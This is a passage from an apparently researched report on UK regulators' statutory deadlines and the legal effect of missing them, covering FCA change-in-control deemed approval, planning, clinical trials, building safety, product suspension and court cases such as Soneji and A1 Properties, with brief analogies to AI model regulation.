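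If a deal is void because the buyer completed it without approval, ministers can validate it, which makes it legally effective. They must either validate the deal or call it in within six months of learning about it. They received 42 applications for validation in 2025-26. They also identified 42 possible offences of completing without approval, but imposed no fines, according to Clifford Chance. Buyers who break the rule by mistake therefore seem to face little punishment, though they risk an order against the completed deal. Two of the year's nine final orders followed applications for validation.

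If a deal did not require approval, a missed deadline usually helps the buyer, because section 13 doesn't apply and the buyer can complete unless ministers have made an interim order. An interim order ends when a final decision takes effect, when ministers revoke it, or at a time the order sets, so it can outlast the assessment period. The buyer can ask ministers to revoke the order, and they must consider the request as soon as practicable.

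A buyer left without a decision can also go to court. Onwurah told the committee that this was no help to a start-up, which could run out of money before a judge heard the case. She proposed a complaints officer, modelled on the one at the CMA, who could settle disputes about procedure and missed timelines more quickly. Zahawi thought this would be "unnecessarily bureaucratic", because companies could already speak to a senior official or seek judicial review, and because the government would have to report to Parliament every year.

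## What happens when the FCA does not decide in time?

If the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not decide within 60 working days whether someone may buy into a regulated financial firm, the law treats the purchase as approved. The FCA can stop the clock only once. Neither merger control nor national security screening in Britain has a rule as favourable to the buyer. The FCA also has a deadline for deciding whether a new firm may start a financial business, but if it misses that one, the firm keeps waiting.

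### Who has to ask first

Part XII of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires anyone who decides to acquire or increase control over an authorised firm (one with permission to carry on regulated business) to seek approval first. Control begins at 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent company, or at a smaller stake that gives the holder significant influence over the firm's management. An owner must seek approval again before reaching 20%, 30% and 50%. People who act together must add up their holdings, so two sisters who plan to buy 6% each and vote as one would normally need approval.

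The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, handles purchases of the roughly 1,500 banks, insurers and large investment firms that it supervises. The FCA handles the rest. The PRA must consult the FCA before it decides, and the FCA can direct the PRA to object to a purchase if there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. The consultation does not extend the time limit.

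A buyer who doesn't notify, or who notifies and then completes too early, commits an offence and risks a fine. A buyer who completes after the regulator has objected can be imprisoned for up to two years. Unlike the national security rules, the Act doesn't make the purchase void.

The regulator can object only if the buyer's information is incomplete or if there are reasonable grounds based on six matters: the buyer's reputation, the buyer's finances, the reputation and experience of the people who will run the firm, the firm's ability to keep meeting its regulatory requirements, the new group's structure, and any suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. It must disregard "the economic needs of the market", so it can't reject a buyer because the country already has enough banks.

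### Sixty working days and one interruption

The regulator must acknowledge a complete notice by the end of the second working day after receiving it. Section 189 of the Act then gives it 60 working days to decide, counting the day of the acknowledgement as the first. The regulator must tell the buyer in writing when that period will end.

Under section 190 of the Act, the regulator can ask for more information until the 50th working day. Its first request stops the clock until the answer arrives, for up to 20 working days. The cap rises to 30 if the buyer is based or regulated outside the UK and Gibraltar, or if it is not supervised in the UK as a bank, insurer, investment firm or fund manager. An ordinary company therefore gets the longer cap. Later requests don't stop the clock.

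Ministers reviewing a deal on national security grounds can stop the clock each time they have something relevant to ask, but the FCA can do so only once. If it uses that interruption on a minor point in the second week, it cannot stop the clock again for a serious question in the tenth.

A buyer can't exploit the cap by refusing to answer. The clock restarts once the cap runs out, but the regulator can then object on the ground that the information is incomplete.

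By the 60-day deadline, the regulator must either approve the purchase or give a warning notice, which proposes to object or to attach conditions. Section 189 sets no date for the decision notice that follows, so a final refusal can take longer than 60 days. The buyer can complete at once by complying with any proposed conditions, but must wait if the regulator proposes to object, and can take the case to a tribunal only after the decision notice.

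Suppose a software company in Leeds wants to buy 25% of a wealth manager that the FCA regulates. It files a complete notice on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Working days used |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 6 January | The FCA acknowledges the notice as complete | 1 |
| Monday 1 February | The FCA asks where the purchase money comes from, and the clock stops | 18 |
| Monday 15 March | The 30-day cap has run out, so the clock restarts without an answer | 19 |
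| Monday 22 March | The company answers | 24 |
| Tuesday 20 April | The FCA asks more questions, and the clock keeps running | 43 |
| Thursday 29 April | Last day for the FCA to ask for information | 50 |
| Friday 14 May | The period ends | 60 |

Without the interruption, the period would have ended on Thursday 1 April. If the FCA has sent the company nothing by the end of 14 May, 130 days after the filing, the law treats the purchase as approved. An objection on Monday 17 May would be too late to stop it.

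### What the buyer gets from silence

A deemed approval lasts as long as a written one, which is a year unless the regulator has set a different period. A buyer who completes the purchase after the approval expires commits an offence.

Neither kind of approval protects the owner for good. Under section 191A, the regulator can object to an existing owner if it reasonably believes that it has grounds under the same six matters, and the FCA warns on its *Change in control* page that it can do this at any time. It can then suspend the votes attached to the shares and block dividends. If it confirms its objection, it can ask a court to order a sale. A regulator that misses the deadline can therefore no longer stop the purchase, but it can still remove the owner. This makes deemed approval less alarming than it sounds, though a dishonest owner could do a lot of damage before the regulator acts.

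Section 190A removes deemed approval in one situation, the rescue of a failing bank or investment firm. The Bank of England may need to transfer the firm's shares to a new owner over a weekend, before the regulator has finished assessing that owner. The transfer goes ahead, but the Bank exercises the voting rights until the regulator decides. The new owner then gets those rights if the regulator approves, and the Bank can order it to sell if the regulator objects. Separating ownership from control in this way lets the rescue proceed without overriding the assessment.

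### Calling a notice incomplete

The 60 days don't begin until the regulator acknowledges a complete notice, and the regulator decides whether a notice is complete. The FCA's *Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions and Increases in Control* (FG24/5, 2024) treats a notice as complete when it contains all the required information "to a satisfactory level" for the assessment to start. The FCA can ask for more information in complicated cases, such as a purchase that relies on heavy borrowing or a stake of 20% or more for a private equity fund. Like the CMA before a merger review, the FCA encourages buyers to talk to it before they submit a notice, and it sometimes asks to see drafts.

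If a notice is incomplete, the Act requires the regulator to say so "as soon as reasonably practicable". The FCA aims to do that within two working days and to list what is missing within ten, but the clock does not start if it misses these targets. Under the Act, the clock also does not start automatically if the regulator fails to acknowledge a complete notice on time.

The guidance allows the FCA to decide later that a notice it accepted was incomplete, especially if new information emerges or the deal changes. Under section 189, the deal is not deemed approved if the FCA tells the buyer this before the period ends. Read literally, the section would let the FCA do so on day 59, though a court might object if the FCA's only purpose was to avoid the deadline.

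A regulator can interrupt the clock only once and for a limited time, but it can find a notice incomplete more than once, with no cap on the delay. This gives regulators an incentive to call notices incomplete. In the experience of Omar Salem, a lawyer at Linklaters, they often did so when a notice met the published requirements but they had questions about it. They rarely used the interruption, which exists for such questions. This is one lawyer's account, written before FG24/5, but it matches complaints from elsewhere in the industry.

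### The queue in 2022

For part of 2022, notices waited weeks before anyone at the FCA judged whether they were complete. *Improving regulatory efficiency on authorisations* (2023), from the financial industry body TheCityUK, cites a June 2022 notice in which the FCA admitted that complete notifications were taking about a month and a half to reach a case officer. Radmore's *FCA updates on change in control delays* put the delay at around six weeks and explained that the case officer would only then confirm whether the notice was complete. Six weeks is half the statutory period, and it is hard to see how the FCA could have met its duty to acknowledge complete notices within two days while the queue lasted.

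One person TheCityUK interviewed told clients to allow about seven months for a change in control. Another said the FCA was slow to acknowledge applications and only sometimes backdated the start of the clock. A former FCA supervisor said staff picked up whichever case was about to pass its deadline. If so, a case whose clock hadn't started would have gone to the back of the queue.

TheCityUK lobbies for the firms that were complaining, and only 40 of them answered its survey, which covered several kinds of application. But the FCA confirmed the queue in a notice, and it barely showed in the official figures. The FCA recorded 98.9% of change in control cases as on time in 2021/22, with 12 late. The PRA reported 100% on time in each of the four years to 2021/22.

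### Late decisions and approval by silence

The FCA now publishes figures that partly address Salem's complaint that its percentages ignored the wait for a complete notice. *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* (2026) reports how long cases took from first receipt, whether or not the notice was complete. From January to March 2026, the median change-in-control case took 41 calendar days, and three-quarters took 65 or fewer. Sixty working days are at least 84 calendar days, so findings of incompleteness did not keep most buyers waiting longer than that.

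The figures give much less information about the slowest 25% of cases, about 90 in those three months. The FCA could treat a notice as incomplete for four months, decide 50 working days after accepting it, and still count the decision as on time. It doesn't publish how many notices it called incomplete or how often it interrupted the assessment period. Simple cases also pull the median down, because the FCA accepts shorter forms for reorganisations within a group and for some fund managers with small stakes.

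One of the 365 cases in that quarter missed the deadline, which the FCA attributed to an "operational error". If the FCA had sent the buyer neither a decision nor a finding of incompleteness by the last day, section 189 would have treated the acquisition as approved. The FCA's figures don't name the firm or give the outcome. The 13 late cases in 2020/21 and 2021/22 could also have ended in approval this way. These cases are the closest the official figures come to documenting approvals by silence, and the figures don't show what kind of buyer benefited.

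They are also very rare. The FCA closed 1,221 change in control cases in 2025/26 and was late once. regalert.today's *PRA Authorisations Performance Report 2025/26 Q4* (2026) also describes high compliance by the PRA, including on changes in control.

### A new firm's first authorisation

A business needs authorisation before it can offer regulated financial services. The FCA, or the PRA for a bank or insurer, has six months to decide on a complete application and 12 months from receipt to decide on an incomplete one. If the regulator misses the limit, the applicant still has no authorisation and can't offer those services.

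Parliament is shortening these limits. According to HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026), the six months will become four and the 12 months will become ten. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines* (2026) explains that the Treasury thought slow decisions made Britain less attractive to international firms. The change is in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was at committee stage in the Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament, so the older limits still apply in law. The FCA has been working towards the shorter limits voluntarily and has reported against them since the last quarter of 2025. The Treasury does not plan to change the 60-day limit for changes in control.

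| | Change in control | First authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a complete application | 60 working days | 6 months, falling to 4 |
| Limit for an incomplete application | None | 12 months, falling to 10 |
| If the regulator misses the limit | Deemed approval | No automatic result |
| FCA decisions after the current limit, 2025/26 | 1 of 1,221 | 23 of 1,172 |

The rules for new firms set a final date for deciding even an incomplete application, which the change in control rules do not. The FCA still benefits from calling an application incomplete, because that doubles its time to decide. One business told TheCityUK that the FCA had raised a doubtful query after two months and then had 12 months to decide. That business was an existing firm adding to its permissions, but the same limits apply.

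The FCA was late far more often with new firms. Measured against the shorter targets, it decided 92.3% of new-firm applications on time from January to March 2026, but only 59.3% of those from consumer investment firms, whose median wait was 241 days. Some of the difference is because the work is harder, but the FCA also treats the deadlines for new firms and changes in control differently. It says that it will not always meet its statutory targets in complex cases, and that it is right to take longer over them. It recently lowered the share of on-time decisions needed for a "green" rating from 98% to 95% for most applications, but kept it at 100% for changes in control, where missing a deadline has an automatic consequence and the FCA apparently plans never to miss one.

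Several respondents to the Treasury's consultation asked for either shorter limits on particular applications or "true deadlines, rather than targets". One opposed shorter limits altogether, fearing weaker safeguards. In its response, the government shortened the limits and added a power to change them by secondary legislation, but attached no consequence to missing them.

### Why only one of them gets deemed approval

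The two regimes place the burden of proof on different sides. A buyer can go ahead unless the regulator finds reasonable grounds to object, so a regulator that misses the deadline has failed to make its case. A new firm has to show that it meets minimum standards, and the regulator's silence is not evidence that it does. Deemed approval would therefore suit an AI law that let a regulator object to a release only on listed grounds. It would be a poor fit for a law that required developers to prove their models safe, because a developer could get clearance without proving anything.

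History probably helps explain the default too. The present change in control rules date from March 2009, when regulations rewrote them to implement an EU directive. The directive was partly meant to stop national regulators from using delay to keep foreign buyers out of their countries' banks, and the duty to ignore the economic needs of the market has the same aim. A strict default makes sense for a regulator that might benefit from delay.

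The harm from a mistake is also different. If the FCA lets an unsuitable buyer through by accident, the firm still has its existing permissions, its capital requirements and a regulator that already knows it. If the FCA authorised a new firm by accident, people could hand their savings to a business that nobody had checked. The FCA's *Enabling business preventing harm* describes authorisation as a way to prevent harm to consumers and make sure firms meet minimum standards.

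## What do other UK regimes do when time runs out?

In England, some developers can start work if the council has not answered them within 56 days. Until April 2026 a similar rule covered many clinical trials, but the government dropped it. In other regimes, an applicant whose regulator is late may be able to appeal or make a request to a minister, or may have no remedy. But in product safety, the regulator's hold on a product expires when the time limit is reached.

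### Planning permission by silence

Most building work in England needs planning permission from the local council. For some kinds of work, ministers have granted permission in advance through a 2015 order, and the developer only has to ask whether the council wants to approve certain details. Lawyers call this prior approval. When it applied to turning offices into flats, the council could look at transport, contamination, flooding, noise and natural light. If the council didn't notify the developer of a decision within 56 days of receiving the application, the developer could begin.

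In 2018 a developer, J.J. Gluck, tried to rely on that rule in Crawley. Lord Justice Newey (2020) described the dispute in *Gluck v Secretary of State for Housing Communities and Local Government*. Gluck applied on 5 March to turn two office buildings into 75 flats. On 26 April a planning officer told Gluck's consultant that the council was about to refuse the application because of noise from nearby businesses. Gluck wanted a noise expert to meet the council first, so the consultant emailed that Gluck "would be willing" to accept a decision by 12 May. The officer replied "Thanks for your email" and mentioned talking to a manager.

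The expert missed the meeting and the promised report never came. Instead, on 7 May, Gluck's solicitors wrote that the 56 days were over, that the council had never agreed in writing to more time, and that Gluck therefore had permission. The council refused both applications within days.

Gluck lost before a planning inspector, the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The appeal judges held that the two sides can extend the 56 days by agreement. Otherwise, a council waiting for one more report might have to refuse, and the developer would have to apply again. They also held that an oral agreement is enough if there is a written record of it, and that the officer's thanks counted as that record. Newey thought each side must write something, but the other two judges disagreed. The point did not affect the result. Newey added that the agreement has to identify the longer period, so a general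 promise of more time is not enough.

The result is sensible, but it took more than two and a half years to settle whether the council's silence had granted permission for 75 flats, and the answer depended on an email. A regulator whose silence has legal effect needs to keep careful records of every extension.

Ministers have since replaced the right to convert offices with a wider one for commercial buildings, but kept the 56-day rule. They can also take a prior approval decision away from the council, in which case silence no longer counts as approval. For a few other projects, such as a bridge or dam built under a local Act of Parliament, the order requires actual approval, so a developer who hears nothing can only appeal. The High Court drew this distinction in *Gluck v SSHCLG* (2020).

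The same is true of an ordinary planning application. The council usually has eight weeks, or 13 for a major development. If it misses the limit, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State as though the council had refused, or keep waiting. If the decision is very late, the council may also have to refund the fee.

### Clinical trials and the end of approval by silence

Anyone who wants to test a medicine on people needs authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. Under regulation 18 of *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, as it stood until April 2026, the MHRA had 30 days to respond to a valid request. If it gave no notice in that time, the trial counted as authorised. If it objected and the sponsor (the company or university behind the trial) sent an amended request,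 the trial counted as authorised unless the MHRA responded by day 60. An ethics committee's silence never counted as approval, so a sponsor could not start just because the MHRA was late.

Higher-risk products needed written authorisation. Regulations 19 and 20 of the same regulations listed gene and cell therapies, tissue-engineered products, products containing genetically modified organisms, unlicensed products made with certain biotechnologies (such as monoclonal antibodies), and medicines with a biological active ingredient. Trials that put living animal cells into patients had no time limit.

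These lists depended on the type of product and did not include new chemical drugs that nobody had ever taken. The MHRA could require written authorisation for such a drug because of its "special characteristics", but only if it told the sponsor within seven days, and a regulator with a long queue might not open the file by then.

In 2023 the MHRA had a queue of clinical trial applications. According to its *Performance Metrics Assessment of Clinical Trial Authorisation Applications and Substantial Amendments* (2023), first reviews in July took an average of 119 days for patient trials, almost four times the limit, and 51 days for early trials in healthy volunteers. In its reply to an information request, *FOI 23/343* (2023), the agency said that 311 applications were waiting and that one review that year had taken 237 days.

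Going by the wording of regulation 18, many of those trials already had the MHRA's authorisation, but the agency counted them as waiting in its figures and recorded none as authorised by silence. Sponsors may have had good reasons not to rely on the rule. Since January 2022 they had applied to the MHRA and the ethics committee together, so some may not have had a separate ethics opinion. Hospitals and insurers would probably also have wanted a letter from the regulator before anyone received a dose.

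The MHRA cleared most of the queue in one month, assessing 320 new trial applications in August after only 38 in July, and then said it was working within its statutory time limits again. The prospect of deemed approval hadn't kept it on time, although the FCA, which faces a similar rule, almost never misses its limit for changes in control. This may be because a buyer of shares can go ahead as soon as the FCA's time runs out, while a trial sponsor needs other people to act on a deemed approval from the MHRA.

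*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* replaced these rules on 28 April 2026. The MHRA and the ethics committee now have seven days to confirm that an application is valid, and must then "take all reasonable steps" to give a joint written decision within 30 days. The new rules don't treat silence as authorisation for any trial.

The new duty is weaker than the one the government described. In its 2023 response to the MHRA consultation, the government promised a maximum of 30 calendar days, which two-thirds of respondents had supported. The Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for applications* still calls the 30 days a maximum, but regulators who have taken all reasonable steps can exceed it without breaking the law.

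Only the sponsor now faces an automatic penalty for missing a deadline. If the regulators can't approve a trial, they ask for more information, and the sponsor has 60 days to reply unless the regulators allow longer. If the sponsor misses that deadline, the law treats the application as rejected. After a full reply, the regulators aim to decide within ten days. The whole process can take 107 days, 47 for the regulators and 60 for the sponsor. If the regulators need expert advice, they can add 90 days to the first stage and 30 to the last, or 60 to the last for gene, cell and tissue therapies.

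The government also sped up approval for low-risk trials. A sponsor can now describe a trial as notifiable if it knows of no significant safety concerns and, for example, the medicine already has UK approval for the same use, or regulators in the EU or the United States have approved the trial. Trials involving children, pregnant women or a medicine's first use in people don't qualify. The MHRA can authorise a notifiable trial based on the sponsor's description, without further assessment. The Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Clinical Trial Authorisation (CTA) Application Flowchart* describes an older scheme that let sponsors go ahead if the MHRA raised no objection within 14 days. Sponsors must now wait for the MHRA to authorise the trial. The MHRA's *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials* estimated in 2023 that about 20% of applications could use a similar 14-day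 route.

### Environmental permits and refusal on request

Landfill sites, incinerators and many factories in England and Wales need an environmental permit. If the regulator misses its time limit, the applicant can serve a notice, and the application counts as refused from that day. The applicant can then appeal. The rule is in *Time limits for determination*, a paragraph in Schedule 5 to *The Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016*.

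The limit for a new permit is usually three months, or four if the regulator has to consult the public. Days spent waiting for information the regulator has requested do not count.

Leaving the choice to the applicant makes sense, because an automatic refusal would harm an applicant who was about to get a permit. A waste company can keep waiting if it trusts the regulator, or ask someone else to decide if it doesn't. The new activity can't start in the meantime, so the regulator's delay doesn't expose the neighbours to pollution from it.

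This rule does not cover permits for radioactive substances on nuclear sites. The exception stops the operator from using a missed deadline to move the decision to an appeal. It does not make the public safer in the meantime, because deemed refusal would not allow an unsafe activity anyway.

### The Building Safety Regulator's 12 weeks

Since October 2023, developers in England have needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before starting work on a high-rise residential building, under a rule introduced after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) calls this approval stage, known as gateway 2, a "mandatory stop/go point". The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period.

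The regulator has rarely kept to these limits. According to Housing Today (2026), the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks in August 2025. That month, the regulator set up an innovation unit to take over new-build cases from a system with a large backlog. The regulator has since become a standalone body and tried handling applications in batches. The median for new buildings has nearly halved, but it is still well outside the limit.

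FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry, published the medians for 11 May to 1 August 2026. The second column gives the statutory limit.

| Type of work | Limit | Median approval time |
|---|---|---|
| New high-rise buildings | 12 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Refurbishment of existing buildings | 8 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Remediation, such as replacing dangerous cladding | 8 weeks | 34 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 8 or 12 weeks | 24 weeks |

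In the same period, the regulator made 340 decisions, while 300 other applications were invalid or withdrawn, all but 43 of them for refurbishment. Some were probably poor applications, but the FCA's experience suggests that a regulator under pressure may also find more faults in the paperwork. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) recorded 403 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November, 92% of them approvals. The regulator's *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026) put live applications at 952 in late June, and BCIS counted 1,687 on 1 November, though the two counts may not cover the same applications.

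A missed limit doesn't allow work to start. Under the Building Act 1984, an applicant who hasn't agreed to more time can ask the Secretary of State to decide the application. This keeps the safety check in place and gives the applicant another route to a decision when the regulator is late. But the Secretary of State would need the same scarce fire and structural engineers, and an applicant who has already waited six months may not want to start again with someone new. Many applicants would therefore have reason to agree to an extension.

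### Product suspension notices

Most consumer products can go on sale without approval, so the state has to act to stop a sale. Under section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, trading standards officers who reasonably suspect that goods break safety rules can ban the supplier from supplying the goods for up to six months by serving a suspension notice.

If officers suspect that a batch of phone chargers overheats, they can serve a notice that stops the importer from selling them for up to six months while a laboratory tests them. If the tests find a fault, the officers can prosecute or ask a court to order forfeiture of the goods. If they do neither within the six months, the notice lapses and the importer can sell the chargers again. The officers can't serve a second notice for the same goods unless a prosecution or forfeiture case is still pending. The importer can appeal to a magistrates'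 court during the six months, and may be entitled to compensation if there was nothing wrong with the chargers.

Officers need only suspicion to issue a notice, but they bear the risk of running out of time. A notice also does nothing about chargers already in people's homes, just as a halt does little about an open-weight model people have already downloaded.

Ministers may replace parts of this system, since the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets them write new product safety rules through regulations.

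### The general rule on silence

Britain also has a general rule of deemed approval for many of the licences and permissions that service businesses need. It is in the Provision of Services Regulations 2009, which implemented an EU directive and remained in force after Brexit. Under regulation 19, the authority must set a reasonable time limit and publish it in advance. It can extend the limit once, for a limited time, if the issue is complex, and must tell the applicant why before the original limit expires. If it still hasn't decided by the deadline, the law treats the authorisation as granted, unless different arrangements are in place.

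Those arrangements need an overriding reason in the public interest, which can include the interests of third parties. This exception is large in practice. Councils often state on their licensing pages whether "tacit consent" applies, and for many licences it doesn't, because the council considers that it must process the application first. The regulations also exclude whole sectors, including financial services, healthcare and gambling. Overall, the regulations are closer to a duty to justify withholding tacit consent than to a general right to go ahead.

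If Parliament created a licence for AI services without providing for missed deadlines, developers might argue that this rule applied. Parliament could easily exclude the rule in the statute, but it would have to remember to do so.

### Whether defaults follow the harm

The table compares the main time limits in these regimes with those for mergers, national security and financial services. The lengths are in calendar days and exclude the time before the clock starts.

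| Regime | What starts the clock | Length in calendar days | What stops or extends it | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, phase 1 | The CMA accepts the filing | 56 | A merging company's late answer to a formal notice | The CMA can't refer the deal to phase 2 |
| Merger, phase 2 | Reference | 168, or 224 if extended | Late answers, or agreement | Lapse |
| National security, first review | Officials accept the notification | 42 | Nothing | None; a deal that needs approval stays barred |
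| National security, full assessment | Call-in notice | 42, or 105 if extended | Any information or attendance notice, or agreement | None; a deal that needs approval stays barred |
| FCA, change in control | The FCA acknowledges a complete notice | 84 | One stop of up to 28 or 42 days | Deemed approval |
| FCA, new firm | Complete application | About 180 | Nothing | None; the firm can't start |
| Planning, prior approval | The council receives the application | Usually 56 | Agreement | Work may start |
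| Planning, ordinary application | Valid application | 56, or 91 for major schemes | Agreement | Right to appeal |
| Clinical trials since April 2026 | Regulators confirm that the application is valid | 30, or 120 with expert advice | Nothing in the first review | None; the trial can't start |
| Environmental permits | Valid application | About 90 to 120 | Information requests | Deemed refusal, if the applicant chooses |
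| Gateway 2 | Valid application | 84, or 56 for existing buildings | Agreement | Applicant can ask the Secretary of State to decide |
| Product suspension | The officers serve the notice | Up to about 180 | Nothing, but a pending court case allows a second notice | Lapse |

A regulator's silence does not normally count as approval where a mistake could kill people or be impossible to correct. This applies to high-rise buildings and national security, and it applied to gene therapy trials even under the old trial rules. Some of the regimes that do treat silence as approval also let the regulator act later, as the FCA can against an unsuitable owner.

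The pattern does not hold outside those extreme cases. If the council misses its deadline, a shopkeeper who wants a new shopfront can only appeal, but a developer who wants to turn an office block into 51 flats can start work. The flats are harder to undo, and the inspector in the Crawley case thought the noise would significantly affect the residents' quality of life. The old clinical trial rules treated the MHRA's silence as approval to trial a chemical that no human had taken before.

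A better guide is whether the applicant has a right to go ahead unless the regulator objects, which is the difference between the FCA's two regimes. Ministers had granted permission for the Crawley conversions in advance and left the council a few questions to answer. Someone who wants to open a landfill site or build a tower block has no such right, so the regulator's silence leaves them where they were. The old clinical trial rule was an exception, because sponsors had no right to test drugs on people until the MHRA authorised it, and the government abolished that rule.

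None of these defaults takes much account of the harm that delay can do. The Building Safety Regulator has eight weeks to decide a remediation application, but its median time is 34 weeks. Meanwhile, people go on living behind the cladding that the owner has applied to remove.

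## What do the courts do when a deadline is missed and the statute is silent?

UK courts usually let a late decision stand. They strike it down if the statute shows that Parliament meant the power to end with the deadline, or if the delay has been unfair to someone. A court can also order a late regulator to decide, but getting that order normally takes longer than a hold of a few weeks.

Parliament often sets a deadline without saying what happens if a regulator misses it, as in the rules on national security reviews, new financial firms and clinical trials.

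### Mandatory and directory requirements

Judges used to classify procedural requirements as either "mandatory" or "directory". Evans (2018), in *Mandatory and directory rules*, explains that breaking a mandatory rule necessarily invalidated the process that followed. Breaking a directory rule did not, though public bodies still had to comply in substance with some directory rules. Statutes rarely used either word, so judges had to choose the label themselves and could easily pick the one that gave the result they preferred.

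The House of Lords began to move away from these labels in November 1979, in a Scottish case that Estates Gazette reported as *London & Clydeside Estates Ltd v Aberdeen City Council and another*. The council wanted three sites for educational use. The company asked it to certify what else could have been built there, because that affected the compensation. The council issued a certificate in October 1974 but left out a required statement of the company's right to appeal within a month. The company appealed too late, then asked the courts to strike down the certificate and order a new one.

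The council replied that it had only two months to issue a certificate, so its power to issue another had expired. The Scottish appeal court agreed, but the House of Lords did not. Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, held that the duty continued after the two months. The legislation let the two sides agree to extend the time, which would make no sense if the council's power ended with the deadline.

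Lord Hailsham still called the missing statement mandatory, and thought the certificate invalid whether or not the omission had misled the company. But he warned against forcing cases into rigid categories and described a "spectrum of possibilities". At one extreme, a public body defies a basic obligation so flagrantly that people can ignore its act. At the other, the mistake is too trivial for a court to act on. In between, and perhaps in most cases, the person affected has to ask a court to rule.

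The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, stopped sorting time limits into "mandatory" and "directory" in *Wang v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (1994). A deputy tax commissioner in Hong Kong had taken longer than the "reasonable time" the law allowed to make two determinations. Lord Slynn asked whether the legislature intended the official to meet the time limit, and if so, whether it intended an official who missed it to lose the power to decide. He answered yes to the first question and no to the second. The taxpayer could have asked a court to compel an earlier decision. Cancelling the late determinations would have cost the government revenue and been unfair to other taxpayers, while the delay did not necessarily do the taxpayer any real harm.

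A "reasonable time" has no obvious last day, so a rule that ended the commissioner's power when that time ran out would have been hard to apply. A limit of 30 working days doesn't have that problem, so *Wang* is a weaker precedent for fixed deadlines than for vague ones.

### Soneji and the intention of Parliament

*R v Soneji* (2005) involved a fixed limit. The law let judges postpone confiscation proceedings for up to six months, or longer in exceptional circumstances. In a money-laundering case where two defendants had pleaded guilty, the judge made confiscation orders more than 18 months after sentencing, and nobody had considered whether the circumstances were exceptional. The Court of Appeal quashed the orders, but the House of Lords restored them.

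Lord Steyn thought the old labels had "outlived their usefulness". He asked instead "whether Parliament can fairly be taken to have intended total invalidity". Parliament wanted judges to confiscate the profits of crime, and had limited postponement to make sentencing work properly. Letting offenders keep the money because a judge was late would have served neither aim.

Lord Rodger gave two examples of missed deadlines. A daughter who has to be home by eleven must still come home if she is late. A conjuror booked for a birthday party has nothing left to perform if he arrives the next day. When an official misses a statutory deadline, the court has to decide whether the official must still act, like the daughter, or has nothing left to do, like the conjuror.

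The UK Supreme Court applied the same approach to a heroin dealer in *R v Guraj* (2016). Prosecutors lost track of the confiscation case for a year and failed to apply for more time before the postponement ran out. The Court of Appeal quashed an order for £57,458, but the Supreme Court restored it. Lord Hughes saw "simply no reason at all" why an application made a day late should be fatal. But he added that after such a breach a judge should make an order only if satisfied that it would cause no substantial unfairness. A very long delay might itself point to unfairness, because people may have arranged their affairs as though they no longer faced confiscation. Guraj's lawyers accepted that he had suffered no unfairness.

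These cases are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a regulator that misses a deadline. In both, the court had a duty to make the order, and the person objecting wanted to keep the proceeds of crime. A company that has done nothing wrong and has planned around the deadline has a stronger case for enforcing it.

### The current approach

The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *A1 Properties (Sunderland) Ltd v Tudor Studios RTM Company Ltd* (2024). Investors who owned flats in a converted factory in Leicester set up a company to take over management of the building. The law required the company to notify every landlord, but it did not notify A1 Properties, which held long leases on the communal areas. The statute did not specify the consequence of this omission.

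The court held that judges should ask which consequence of a breach best fits the whole statutory scheme. They should consider the purpose of the requirement, and whether anyone would suffer prejudice or injustice if the process stood despite the breach. A1 Properties lost because a tribunal had already approved the takeover in a case that A1 had joined, and A1 had no good objection to add.

Courts will still enforce some rules strictly. Shwenn's *A decision of consequence* quotes the judges' warning that Parliament may have intended a "bright line rule", under which any breach invalidates what follows. One example was the notice a business tenant needs to extend a lease. The judges also presumed that Parliament usually wants reasonable certainty about property and contract rights.

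The judges saw no reason to let someone unaffected by a breach block the process, so a rival bidder probably couldn't overturn a merger clearance just because it came a day late. The takeover in the case was also voidable rather than void, so it was valid unless a landlord who should have been given notice got it set aside.

*A1 Properties* concerned a missing notice rather than a late decision. But the court framed its approach broadly and relied on *Soneji*, so judges will almost certainly apply that approach to regulators' deadlines too.

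### Regulators accused of acting too late

In *James v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1966), the court held that a planning permission was not necessarily open to challenge if the council granted it after the statutory period, though it might be in some circumstances.

In the Court of Appeal case *CMA v Apple Inc. & Ors* (2023), Apple accused the CMA of starting a market investigation too late. The CMA had opened a market study of mobile phone platforms in June 2021. It then had six months to propose a full market investigation and 12 months to start one. It decided against an investigation because it expected new legislation to give it better powers. When that legislation was delayed, the CMA started an investigation in November 2022, about 17 months after the study began.

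The Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for Apple. According to Blackstone Chambers, it held that Parliament had set strict deadlines to limit how long the process could affect businesses. The Court of Appeal reversed this. Brick Court Chambers explains that the deadlines applied to investigations arising within a market study, and that the CMA had a separate power to start an investigation at other times. The CMA won because the deadline did not apply to the power it used, so the case doesn't establish that a regulator can make a decision late when the deadline does apply.

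The High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) is closer. A holding company owned by Chinese state-backed funds had bought 80.2% of FTDI, a semiconductor company founded in Glasgow. The director of the Investment Security Unit learned on 23 May 2023 that the purchase might have taken place. Ministers had six months, counting that day, to call the deal in, and the Act required them to notify the buyer. On 22 November, the last day, officials emailed the notice only to FTDI, asking the company to forward it to the buyer. The buyer received it on 23 November, apparently one day late.

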